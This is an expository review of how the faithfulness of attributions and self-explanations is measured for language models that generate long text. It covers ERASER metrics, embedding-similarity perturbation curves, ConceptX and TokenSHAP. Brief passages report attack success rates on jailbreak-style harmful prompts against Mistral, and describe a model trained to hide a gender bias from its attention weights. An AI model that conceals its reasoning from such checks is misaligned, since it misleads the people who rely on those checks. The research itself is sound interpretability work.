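# Measuring the Faithfulness of Explanations When the Model Writes Long Text

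## What faithfulness means and why long text makes it hard to measure

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes why a language model produced a given output. Researchers study faithfulness because a model computes its text from billions of parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers. A usable explanation has to come from a further procedure, which may get the reasons wrong. Researchers developed the standard tests for such errors on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Language models now mostly write sentences and paragraphs, so evaluators who apply these tests to them have to make decisions that didn't arise with classifiers.

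### Faithful, plausible, and true to a source

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two examples of how much the two can differ. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. If an evaluator instead asked people which features they would use to make the prediction, and presented their answer as the model's reasons, people would find the explanation entirely convincing even though it had no connection to the model.

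A convincing explanation can do harm if it is wrong about how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment on attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that govern how much it draws on each word. Many people treat these weights as an explanation. The experimenters trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender, so the bias didn't show in the weights.

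Asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness, because if the raters knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people perform better does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would perform better because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached those answers. An explanation that looks odd may still be faithful. If an attribution for a sentiment model puts most of the weight on "the" and "a", either the attribution is wrong or the model depends on those words.

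This description is still loose. Lyu and colleagues note that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run, which is partly why no metric is generally accepted. Jacovi and Goldberg add that evaluators should measure faithfulness in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a single counterexample proves little about how useful the explanation is on the rest.

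"Faithfulness" also has a second, equally common meaning. In work on summarisation and question answering, a text is faithful if it is true to its source. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) uses the word for the fit between generated text and its evidence and context. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which concerns clinical summaries, uses "attribution" in a corresponding sense, to mean matching each piece of the summary to the right source passages. It is easy to have one kind of faithfulness without the other. A model may write a correct sentence about a drug from what it learned in training, and that sentence may happen to agree with the report it was summarising. The summary is then true to its source, but the claim that the sentence came from the report's third paragraph is unfaithful to the model. The metrics discussed below all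 concern the relation between an explanation and the model.

### Attributions and self-explanations

An attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a phrase, a sentence) a score for its influence on the output. Some methods compute the scores by deleting parts and observing how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word. A self-explanation is prose that the model writes about its own output.

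Attributions and prose explanations need different tests. An evaluator can check an attribution by removing the high-scoring words from the input and running the model again. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that this doesn't work for prose, because the explanation is not part of the input and so can't be removed from it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) observes that self-explanations also tend to refer to high-level concepts instead of particular words; a model may write that it considered "the patient's age" when the prompt contains only a birth date. A narrower format makes checking easier. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the model ends its answer with a line meant to list the pieces of outside information it relied on. Leaving out a piece that influenced the answer is an omission error, and listing one that had no influence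 is a false attribution.

### The classifier test

Most current metrics adapt a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to label $j$, the label it predicted from the full input $x$. Let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks as important, and $x \setminus r$ the input without them. Then

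$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier reads a film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 without the words the explanation marks as important, and is 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both results favour the explanation, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when those words were removed.

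Neither measure is enough alone. If a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", an explanation that lists only "superb" may score well on sufficiency because that word alone supports the label, but removing it changes little because "magnificent" remains. An explanation that highlights the entire review gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero but is useless. Evaluators therefore have to set how many words an explanation may include. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the evidence that people had marked.

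Any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and it ignores the order of the words above it. The perturbation curve deals with both problems. The evaluator removes words step by step, starting with the most important, and plots the probability against the share removed. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model processes as units) and average the drops:

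$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big)$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of steps, five in this case, and $r_k$ is the set of tokens removed by step $k$, which is empty at step 0. If the probability of "positive" goes from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30, the drops are 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, and the average over six terms, including the zero drop at step 0, is 0.30. An attribution that picked the same top fifth of the words but ranked them badly would have the same drop at 20 percent and a lower average.

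The size of a drop also depends on the model, so DeYoung and colleagues report random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, random rankings reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058 on this averaged measure. Attention weights reached 0.129, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input, reached 0.187. Attention weights were therefore less faithful than LIME by this test, although they agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280).

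Even here, the test has a weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace it to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for a phrase like "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad".

### What changes when the output is a paragraph

Faithfulness tests for a classifier track one number, the probability of its label. A paragraph has perhaps a hundred tokens, each with its own probability, and a commercial model may return the text with no probabilities at all. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that attribution algorithms need a function that returns a real number, but the model returns text. They therefore add a function that maps the output to a number, which they call a scalarizer and this report calls an output score. Once an evaluator has chosen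 an output score, it replaces the label's probability, and comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve work as before.

Some output scores use the model's probabilities. The evaluator holds the original response fixed and measures how likely the model is to produce it from the altered input. For a one-token response, this is the classifier test with the logarithm of the probability, so it is the most direct extension of that test to long text. Other output scores need only text. The model writes a new response from the altered input, and the evaluator measures how similar it is to the original. The choice of score affects the units of the result. A fall in similarity from 0.9 to 0.7 can't be interpreted by itself, unlike a fall in a label's probability from 0.90 to 0.35. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*,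 list the threshold for a significant change in prediction among the field's unsolved problems.

Similarity is hard to measure because many wordings have the same meaning. "The museum opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." share almost no words. If a perturbation turns one into the other, the reader still gets the same information, but the probability of the exact original wording may drop sharply. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) raises this objection to methods that score the likelihood of particular output tokens.

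The usual answer is to compare meanings through embeddings. A sentence encoder is a separate model that turns a sentence or short passage into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. That vector is the text's embedding. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, evaluators mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

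$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The common procedure for long text embeds the original and the perturbed response as vectors and uses the cosine between them as the output score. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The score reflects the differences a reader would care about only if the encoder registers them.

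A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all those before it, so a slight influence on an early token can change most of the response. Suppose someone asks whether to repot a plant in winter, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 as its first word and "No" 0.49. Deleting a stray "please" from the question could switch the first word to "No", and the model would then write a paragraph arguing against repotting. The two responses would differ almost completely, whereas a classifier with the same near-tie would show a change of only a few hundredths in its probabilities.

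The same divergence can occur by chance, without any perturbation. Chat systems usually sample each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt yields different responses on different runs, and an evaluator cannot tell whether a deletion or the random sampling changed the response. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by taking the most probable token at every step, so the same input gives the same response, at least in principle. Amara and colleagues use it in their 2025 experiments for reproducibility. It does not resolve the near-tie in the plant example, because a greedy decoder takes the most probable word even when the margin is tiny.

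Finally, a response contains many claims and the reader may care about only one of them. In an eight-sentence answer about a medicine, the important sentence may be the one that gives the dose. If the evaluator deletes the line of the prompt that the dose came from, seven sentences can stay as they were, and a comparison of whole responses will hardly move. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) handles this by fixing a target sentence $y_T$ and checking how well each new response still supports it. With $\mathcal{F}$ as the output score, $x_S$ as the selected input sentences and $x \setminus x_S$ as the rest,

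$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x_S), y_T), \quad \mathcal{C} = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S), y_T), \quad \text{Gap} = \mathcal{S} - \mathcal{C}$$

These scores measure levels of agreement, while the classifier version measures drops, so the signs are flipped. A good explanation here has a high $\mathcal{S}$ and a low $\mathcal{C}$. Both conventions are in use, so readers comparing results across papers have to check which one applies.

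The target can be an idea instead of a sentence from the response. The 2025 experiments by Amara and colleagues include 240 instructions that end in "You are a woman." or "You are a man.", chosen to draw out stereotyped answers. For these, one version of their method measures how close each response comes to the idea "woman" or "man" rather than to the original response. The resulting scores explain the gendered part of the answer, not what produced the answer as a whole.

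### Four choices in every metric

A faithfulness metric for long text must specify how to perturb the input, generate a response to the perturbed input, compare it with the original response, and aggregate the comparisons into a score. Two papers can both report "faithfulness" but use different methods for all four steps.

Amara and colleagues keep the top-scoring words of a prompt and replace the others with ellipses. The model then writes a new greedy response of up to 100 tokens, and they compare responses by the cosine between embeddings. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead overwrites whole prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and measures the probability of the original response without generating a new one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained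 Information* (2026) uses an intermediate design. It scores only the label word in classification tasks, and in open-ended tasks it computes a score at every fifth generated token and averages the scores.

Aggregation determines which part of the curve counts and whether a higher or lower score is better. Amara and colleagues average the similarity over all test prompts at each share of words kept, from none to all in steps of a tenth, and higher is better. The attribution-graph evaluation takes the area under a falling probability curve, where lower is better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the size of the fall instead, so a larger area is better. They stop at 20 percent of the tokens, so their score doesn't penalize a method that ranks the first few words well and the rest badly.

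## Comparing embeddings of greedy outputs, step by step

Even without a label to compare, an evaluator can check whether a model gives much the same answer when it sees only the words that an attribution ranks highest. Amara and colleagues based a metric called similarity fidelity on this idea in their 2025 paper on ConceptX, an attribution method that scores the content words of a prompt.

### The procedure and its formula

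One of the prompts in their test data is "How does the temperature affect the speed of sound?" For each such prompt, the evaluator does the following:

1. Generate the original response greedily from the full prompt.
2. Run the attribution method and sort the words by score.
3. Keep a fixed share of the words, from the top of the ranking, and put an ellipsis in place of each of the others.
4. Generate a perturbed response greedily from what is left.
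5. Encode both responses and take the cosine between the two embeddings.

Suppose the attribution ranks "temperature", "speed" and "sound" highest and the evaluator keeps a third of the nine words. The model then receives those three words among six ellipses. It may well still explain that sound travels faster in warm air, and the cosine will be high. If the attribution had put "how", "does" and "the" on top, the model would have had almost nothing to go on. The evaluator averages the cosine over all the test prompts, then repeats steps 3 to 5 with other shares. Each share gives one point on the perturbation curve:

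$$\text{SimFid}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\text{Emb}\big(f(m^{\tau}(x_i))\big),\ \text{Emb}(t_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ prompts, and $m^{\tau}$ is the masking function, which keeps the highest-scoring share $\tau$ of the words. The language model is $f$, so $f(m^{\tau}(x_i))$ is the perturbed response. The original response is $t_i$, and $\text{Emb}$ is the sentence encoder. The step size is 0.1, so each curve has eleven points.

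All attributions should get the same score at each end of the curve. At $\tau = 1$ nothing is missing, so greedy decoding should return the original response, with a cosine of 1. At $\tau = 0$ the input is a row of ellipses, whatever the ranking. Attributions can differ only in between, where only their ranking of the words matters. Two methods that rank the words identically get the same curve, even if one gives nearly all the weight to a single word and the other spreads it more evenly.

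Similarity fidelity measures sufficiency because the evaluator keeps the important words. Amara and colleagues don't report a comprehensiveness curve, so we can't tell from their results whether an attribution has missed a second word that would have produced the same response by itself.

### Where the comparison came from

The formula adapts an earlier one for single words. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, cut the last token off each test sentence and let a model predict the next one. They kept the top-scored share $t$ of the words and measured how far the probability of the model's first choice fell:

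$$\text{Fid}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_{\hat y}(x_i) - f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_i^{(t)})\Big)$$

In this formula, $f_{\hat y}(x_i)$ is the probability of the predicted word $\hat y$ given the full sentence, and $\tilde x_i^{(t)}$ is the sentence with only its top-scored words left. The formula is the sufficiency measure of DeYoung and colleagues, averaged over sentences, with the next word as the label. Lower values are better.

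Several words can often complete a sentence equally well, so Amara and colleagues also added up the changes in probability for the ten most likely next words. The methods they tested with this measure included feature ablation, which replaces one word at a time and measures the effect. On sentences from a dataset about negation, with half the words kept, feature ablation scored 0.239 for GPT-2, against 0.501 for random scores (lower is better). For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.594, slightly worse than the 0.574 for random scores. A method's result on one model may not carry over to another, so evaluators need a random baseline for each.

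The comparison of whole responses came from a different kind of work, which used it to produce attributions. In *TokenSHAP*, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) treated the tokens of a prompt as players in a game and the similarity between responses as the payoff. They ran the model on the prompt with each token removed in turn, and on a random sample of other token combinations. A token's score is the average similarity to the original response for combinations that include it, minus the average for those that don't.

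Horovicz and Goldshmidt measured similarity as the cosine between TF-IDF vectors. A TF-IDF vector has one entry per word, which is large if the word is frequent in that text and rare in the others. These vectors capture only wording, so two paraphrases that share few words appear almost unrelated. They proposed better measures of semantic similarity as future work.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, had the model answer at temperature 0, a setting close to greedy decoding, and compared the answers by sentence embeddings. They masked one token $p_j$ of the prompt at a time and scored it by how far the response moved:

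$$\text{imp}(p_j) = 1 - \cos\big(\text{Emb}(\text{output without } p_j),\ \text{Emb}(\text{original output})\big)$$

If the response doesn't change, the token gets a score of zero. The embedding version did better overall than one based on the probabilities of the output tokens and one that counted the tokens shared by the two responses.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, used embedding similarity to compute exact Shapley values, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt had only approximated. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a set $X$ of input parts, the value of part $x_i$ is

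$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{x_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{x_i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all combinations without $x_i$, and $v(S)$ is the similarity between the answer to the reduced prompt and the answer to the full one. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added.

In an invented example, a medical question mentions two symptoms, "fever" and "rash". The similarity is 0.2 with neither symptom, 0.5 with only "fever", 0.3 with only "rash" and 1 with both. "Fever" raises the similarity by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.5. "Rash" raises it by 0.1 or 0.5, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise in similarity from 0.2 to 1.

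Naudot and colleagues show that this last property can fail when the model samples its answers. The same combination then yields a different similarity each time the model runs, so terms that should cancel no longer do. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the property, but users may then think the model's behaviour is steadier than it is.

### The ConceptX experiment

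ConceptX uses TokenSHAP's sampling scheme but applies it to embeddings and content words. A parser picks out the nouns, verbs and similar words in the prompt, and ConceptX keeps those with many links in ConceptNet, a large graph of general knowledge. Some versions delete the words that a combination leaves out, as TokenSHAP does. Others replace them with antonyms or with neutral words suggested by GPT-4o mini, so that the sentence stays grammatical.

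For the faithfulness test, Amara and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-it, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini. They drew 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, using three random seeds. The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a text into 384 numbers. They replaced the removed words with ellipses because they had seen no significant difference between this and deleting the words or substituting random ones. The baselines were random scores and TokenSHAP. They left out SyntaxShap and other Shapley methods that use the probabilities of single output tokens, because these methods don't extend to full responses.

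The prompts and responses in this experiment are short. According to the main text, the prompts have fewer than 60 tokens, but the appendix gives the limit as 58 characters. The six Alpaca examples printed there all have 55 characters or fewer, which fits the character limit. If the limit was 58 characters, a typical prompt has around ten words, and each step along the curve restores about one of them. Responses are capped at 100 new tokens. One of the six prompts asks for a 200-word explanation of mitosis, so the cap would cut the answer off before the halfway point, and the two embeddings would represent only its opening.

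The versions of ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on all three models. Amara and colleagues found the same on two other datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and GenderBias (their own prompts for drawing out gender stereotypes). A clear lead appears only when $\tau$ is above 0.5. Their explanation is that by then ConceptX has restored every content word and is adding back words like "the" and "of", while TokenSHAP is still missing words that carry meaning. Below 0.5 both methods leave out important words, and in the appendix they describe the two methods' performance in this range as comparable on SST-2 and GenderBias. They published the curves only as plots, so the size of the lead is hard to compare with later work.

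I think this result says less about ConceptX than it seems to.

People usually want short explanations, but ConceptX has no clear advantage when the explanation is short. Any method that puts content words before function words would gain something in the upper half of the curve, even if it ordered the content words at random. The experiment doesn't include such a baseline, which would show how much of ConceptX's lead comes from its scores.

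The GenderBias prompts provide a separate, more direct check on the top of the ranking. The ConceptX methods ranked the gender word ("woman" or "man") first or second in over half of the cases on all three models, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than a tenth. This favours ConceptX if the gender word influenced the responses, but Amara and colleagues acknowledge that not every response shows a strong bias.

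ConceptX also concentrates its scores on fewer words. Amara and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few words hold most of the total score. On Alpaca, the entropy was about 1.4 for ConceptX, 2.39 for TokenSHAP and 2.47 for random scores. Similarity fidelity doesn't capture this difference because it uses only the ranking of the words by score.

The appendix compares the small encoder with a larger one, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per text. Amara and colleagues made this comparison on three other tasks and not on the faithfulness curves:

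- In the gender task, the larger encoder ranked the gender word slightly better.
- In a sentiment task, they removed the top-ranked word from a film review sentence and had a separate classifier measure the shift in sentiment. With Gemma, the shift went from 0.333 to 0.336 for TokenSHAP and from 0.281 to 0.282 for the version of ConceptX that deletes words. For the version with neutral words it fell from 0.252 to 0.237.
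- In a test on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, they removed the top-ranked word and counted how many attacks still succeeded against Mistral. The rate fell from 0.242 to 0.236 for the deleting version of ConceptX and from 0.312 to 0.288 for TokenSHAP.

Most of these changes are small. They come from using a different encoder to produce the attributions, so they don't show whether the faithfulness curves would keep the same order if a different encoder scored the responses.

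Amara and colleagues name two limitations of ConceptX. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of content words, although ignoring function words halves the computing time. ConceptX may also overlook important function words, especially negations. In the prompt "Name three animals that are not mammals", the word "not" changes which answers are correct, but a method that scores only content words may never score it.

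### Producing an attribution and testing one

ConceptX uses the cosine between embeddings both to produce an attribution and to test it. To produce one, it tries many combinations of words from a single prompt and measures which words bring the response closest to the target. To test it, Amara and colleagues take the finished ranking, try one combination per threshold, and average the results over many prompts. When the target is the original response, both stages compare the same kinds of embeddings, so the test favors ConceptX by measuring something it was designed to achieve.

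Two of their variants use a different target, either a reference text or an idea such as "woman". These did about as well as the others on the faithfulness curves, apart from slightly lower scores below 0.5 on GenderBias. Amara and colleagues think this is more likely because the targets were close in meaning to the original responses than because the shared target matters little.

The other researchers used similarity to produce their attributions and then tested them by other means. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into Alpaca prompts and checked whether these words got lower scores than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores a language model gave when asked, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so a difference of 0.017 suggests the test is noisy, and TokenSHAP's difference is only about twice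 as large.

Dong and colleagues replaced the words their method ranked most important in a sentiment prompt with random ones and counted how often the model changed its label. With the embedding version of the method, the label changed in 68 percent of cases on Llama-2, against 29 percent when they replaced the least important words. On GPT-3.5 the figures were 70 and 8 percent. This is good evidence that the method finds influential words, and counting label changes doesn't depend on embeddings. But the models answered with a single word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", so the result may not hold for paragraphs.

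Their second test used longer responses. They added "Give a short answer" to each prompt and checked whether the response shrank more when the added words had a higher score. The correlation was 0.33 on Llama-2 and 0.20 on GPT-3.5. For words elsewhere in the prompt, it was 0.12 on both models, so the scores are only slightly informative about influence on long text.

Naudot and colleagues compared quicker approximations with the full Shapley calculation. Their prompts listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. They computed the full values from the same embedding similarities as the approximations, so agreement shows that an approximation is accurate, but not that the similarities reflect what influenced the answer.

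### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness from four similarities

Two responses from the same model may be fairly similar whatever the evaluator removes, so the evaluator should compare each cosine with the cosine for a random selection of the same size. Suppose the prompt is "Suggest three cheap vegetarian dinners for winter evenings" and an attribution ranks "vegetarian" and "dinners" highest. The evaluator also picks two words at random, say "three" and "evenings", and generates four perturbed responses. The similarities below are invented.

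| | Top two words | Two random words | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only these words | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.81 − 0.55 = 0.26 |
| Remove these words | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.86 − 0.48 = 0.38 |

Given only "vegetarian dinners", the model still suggests meatless meals, and the response stays close to the original. The sufficiency gain is 0.26. Without those two words, the model may suggest cheap things to do on a winter evening, and the similarity drops to 0.48. Removing the random pair instead leaves it at 0.86, so the comprehensiveness gain is 0.86 − 0.48 = 0.38. The order of subtraction is reversed in the second row because lower similarity is better there. Measuring each drop from a perfect similarity of 1 gives the same gain, 0.52 − 0.14 = 0.38.

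In practice, the evaluator should average over many random pairs. Eight words make 28 pairs, and 13 of them contain "vegetarian", "dinners" or both, so a single draw could easily make the baseline look too good.

Published results also show why the random baseline matters. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports an experiment in which models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The evaluators kept or removed the facts each method selected. They split the new biography into sentences and recorded the highest cosine between any of them and the target sentence, so that the rest of the biography wouldn't dilute the comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random selections scored 0.472 when kept and 0.579 when removed, a gap of −0.107. The random selections were sparse by design, so removing them probably left most of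 the facts in place. A method with a gap of zero would therefore have done better than chance.

The gap can be split into two gains over random selection, one from scoring higher when the selected facts are kept and one from scoring lower when they are removed. A version of LIME adapted to text-only access scored 0.685 with its facts kept and 0.385 with them removed, for gains of 0.213 and 0.194. The paper's own method, ESCI, scored 0.486 and 0.463, for gains of 0.014 and 0.116. Keeping the facts ESCI selected reproduced the target sentence barely better than keeping random ones, so nearly all of its advantage over random came from the removal test.

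### Why evaluators use this procedure

The procedure needs only the text of the responses, so Amara and colleagues could run it on GPT-4o mini in the same way as on the two open models. Dong and colleagues also tested a version based on probabilities, but on GPT-3.5 they could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. In their test with "Give a short answer", this version had a correlation of −0.06 on GPT-3.5, compared with 0.20 for embeddings. They think the missing probabilities probably explain the poor results of the probability-based version.

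It also tolerates paraphrase, which matters because a model often rewords its answer when the prompt is shortened. How well this works depends on the encoder and on whether the single greedy response is typical of what the model writes.

Almost all the computing time goes into generating responses rather than comparing their embeddings. Testing one attribution method on 1,000 prompts at the nine thresholds between 0 and 1 takes 9,000 new responses per model. Computing exact Shapley values takes far more, because a single prompt with ten parts has 1,024 combinations, each needing its own response. An evaluator who stores the test responses can later recompute the whole curve with a different encoder without running the language model again.

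## Removing or replacing parts of the input

Every perturbation test measures the explanation and the perturbation together. The response changes partly because the selected words were influential and partly because of how the evaluator removed or replaced them, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

A test on harmful prompts by Amara and colleagues shows how much the choice between removing and replacing words can matter. Without edits, 46.3 percent of the attacks on Mistral succeeded. Removing the word each method chose as most important lowered the rate to 31.2 percent for TokenSHAP and 38.3 percent for random picks, so TokenSHAP looked clearly better than chance. Replacing the chosen words with antonyms gave rates of 34.3 and 34.8 percent, which almost eliminated the advantage. Amara and colleagues explain that harmful prompts mostly depend on nouns such as "drug", which often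 have no antonym. In those cases they substituted a random word, and the harmful request tended to survive.

In the sentiment task, antonyms had the opposite effect. With Gemma, they raised the average shift in sentiment from 0.333 to 0.406 for words chosen by TokenSHAP and from 0.132 to 0.199 for words chosen at random. TokenSHAP's lead over random stayed at about 0.20. Comparing a method with a random baseline can therefore cancel out the effect of the perturbation, but only if the perturbation changes the scores for well-chosen and badly chosen words by about the same amount.

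### One prompt, five perturbations

Suppose an attribution ranks "cold" and "sea" highest in the prompt "Write a short poem about the cold sea in winter". To measure comprehensiveness, the evaluator has to remove these two words, and there are at least five ways to do it.

| Perturbation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Write a short poem about the in winter |
| Masking | Write a short poem about the ... ... in winter |
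| Random words | Write a short poem about the seven ladder in winter |
| Neutral words | Write a short poem about the usual place in winter |
| Antonyms | Write a short poem about the hot land in winter |

Deleting part of the input adds nothing to the prompt but leaves an unnatural sentence. Masking replaces it with a filler that shows the model where something is missing, but the best filler depends on the model. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, learned a special mask token during training. GPT-2 has no such token, so *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) used its end-of-sequence token instead. A chat model may treat ellipses as blanks it should fill in.

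Replacing part of a prompt with random words preserves its length, but the new words may change the request. For example, a prompt for a poem may now ask for a poem about a ladder. The response then differs because of the words added as well as the words removed.

ConceptX deletes a word or replaces it with either a neutral word from GPT-4o mini or an antonym, depending on the version. Amara and colleagues concede that neutrality is ambiguous, and "the usual place", for example, still suggests somewhere on land. They take antonyms from a lexical database, which makes the choice reproducible and avoids a second language model. But a poem about hot land, written after "hot" replaces "cold", doesn't show what happens when "cold" is missing.

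Amara and colleagues then tested all the versions with ellipses. Using the same test for every version is fair in one respect, but ellipses are more like deletion than like antonyms, so the test may favor the deletion version. Edin and colleagues describe a more general form of this criticism, which is that a perturbation metric is itself a kind of attribution method, so it may give higher scores to attributions that resemble it.

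### The out-of-distribution objection

Removing a word from a prompt can leave text like "Write a short poem about the in winter", which is unlike most of the human-written text that language models mostly learn from. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue that a model is unlikely to reason about such an input as it does about the full sentence. If so, the test measures how the model handles broken text, which may have little to do with how it produced the original response.

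A chat model might respond to the broken prompt by asking what the poem should be about, and that question would have very low similarity to the original poem. If the model writes nearly the same wintry poem whichever body of water the prompt names, the word "sea" has little influence on the poem. Deleting it still makes the model ask the question, so the attribution gets a high comprehensiveness score. The sufficiency score, in contrast, can be too low. If the evaluator keeps only "cold sea", the model may ask what the user wants to know about it, and the attribution gets a low score even if those words did determine the poem.

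A random baseline doesn't fully correct for the effect of making prompts unreadable. Random removal often deletes words like "a" or "short", and the prompt remains readable without them. Removing the words chosen by an attribution that favours nouns makes more prompts unreadable, so part of its lead over the baseline may come from this effect. The evaluator can at least count the model's requests for clarification and report them separately.

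Edin and colleagues note that whether a prompt looks like nonsense to people should not affect an evaluation of faithfulness, which concerns the model. The objection to altered prompts applies only if the model itself processes them differently, and evaluators have no simple way to check that.

### Fluent replacements and bounded noise

Instead of removing words, some methods replace them with others that fit the sentence. This keeps the prompt readable but adds new content, and it usually requires a second model.

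Zhao and Shan (2024) compared fluent and random replacements in *ReAGent*, an attribution method. ReAGent replaces a random 30 percent of the tokens, measures how far the probability of the next token falls, and adjusts the importance scores. It repeats this until the original token stays among the model's top three predictions even when most of the low-scoring tokens are replaced. RoBERTa, another model that fills in blanks, supplies the fluent replacements. Across six models, the procedure took 108 to 364 rounds on average with RoBERTa's words and 3,126 to 4,878 with random tokens. However, the attributions from random tokens scored higher on the paper's comprehensiveness metric for all six models. Fluent replacements saved a great deal of computing time, but these results don't show that they produced more faithful attributions.

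Another reply is to blur a word slightly instead of replacing it. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to the vector that represents one input token inside the model. For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the model predicts "basketball". The method works in three steps:

1. For each token, search for the largest amount of noise that leaves the prediction at "basketball".
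2. Take the smallest of these amounts, which belongs to the most sensitive token.
3. Add noise of that size to each token in turn, and score the token by how far the probability of "basketball" falls.

For example, if "the" tolerated noise of size 0.9 and "James" only 0.2, every token would get noise of size 0.2. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report that using this smallest amount gives the most faithful attributions. Their faithfulness score averaged 1.09 over six models with unscaled noise and 1.72 when they divided the noise by its expected length.

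Noiser uses noise to produce attributions, but an evaluator could use the same noise in a faithfulness test. The test would require access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services don't normally provide. The bound on the noise keeps the prediction unchanged, but this doesn't prove that the noisy input resembles the model's training data, since the model could compute the same word in a different way. For longer output, the search for the bound has to be repeated at every token, and in Noiser's test on biographies the models generated only ten tokens.

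### Masking in proportion to the score

Zhao and Aletras respond to the objection with soft perturbation. A token's embedding inside a model is a list of numbers, and they set a random share of these numbers to zero instead of removing the whole token. The share depends on the token's attribution score $a_i$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

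Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the token's embedding, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of ones and zeros of the same length, where each entry is 1 with probability $q$. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. For sufficiency, $q = a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 percent of the numbers in its embedding. For comprehensiveness, $q = 1 - a_i$, so the same token keeps about 20 percent.

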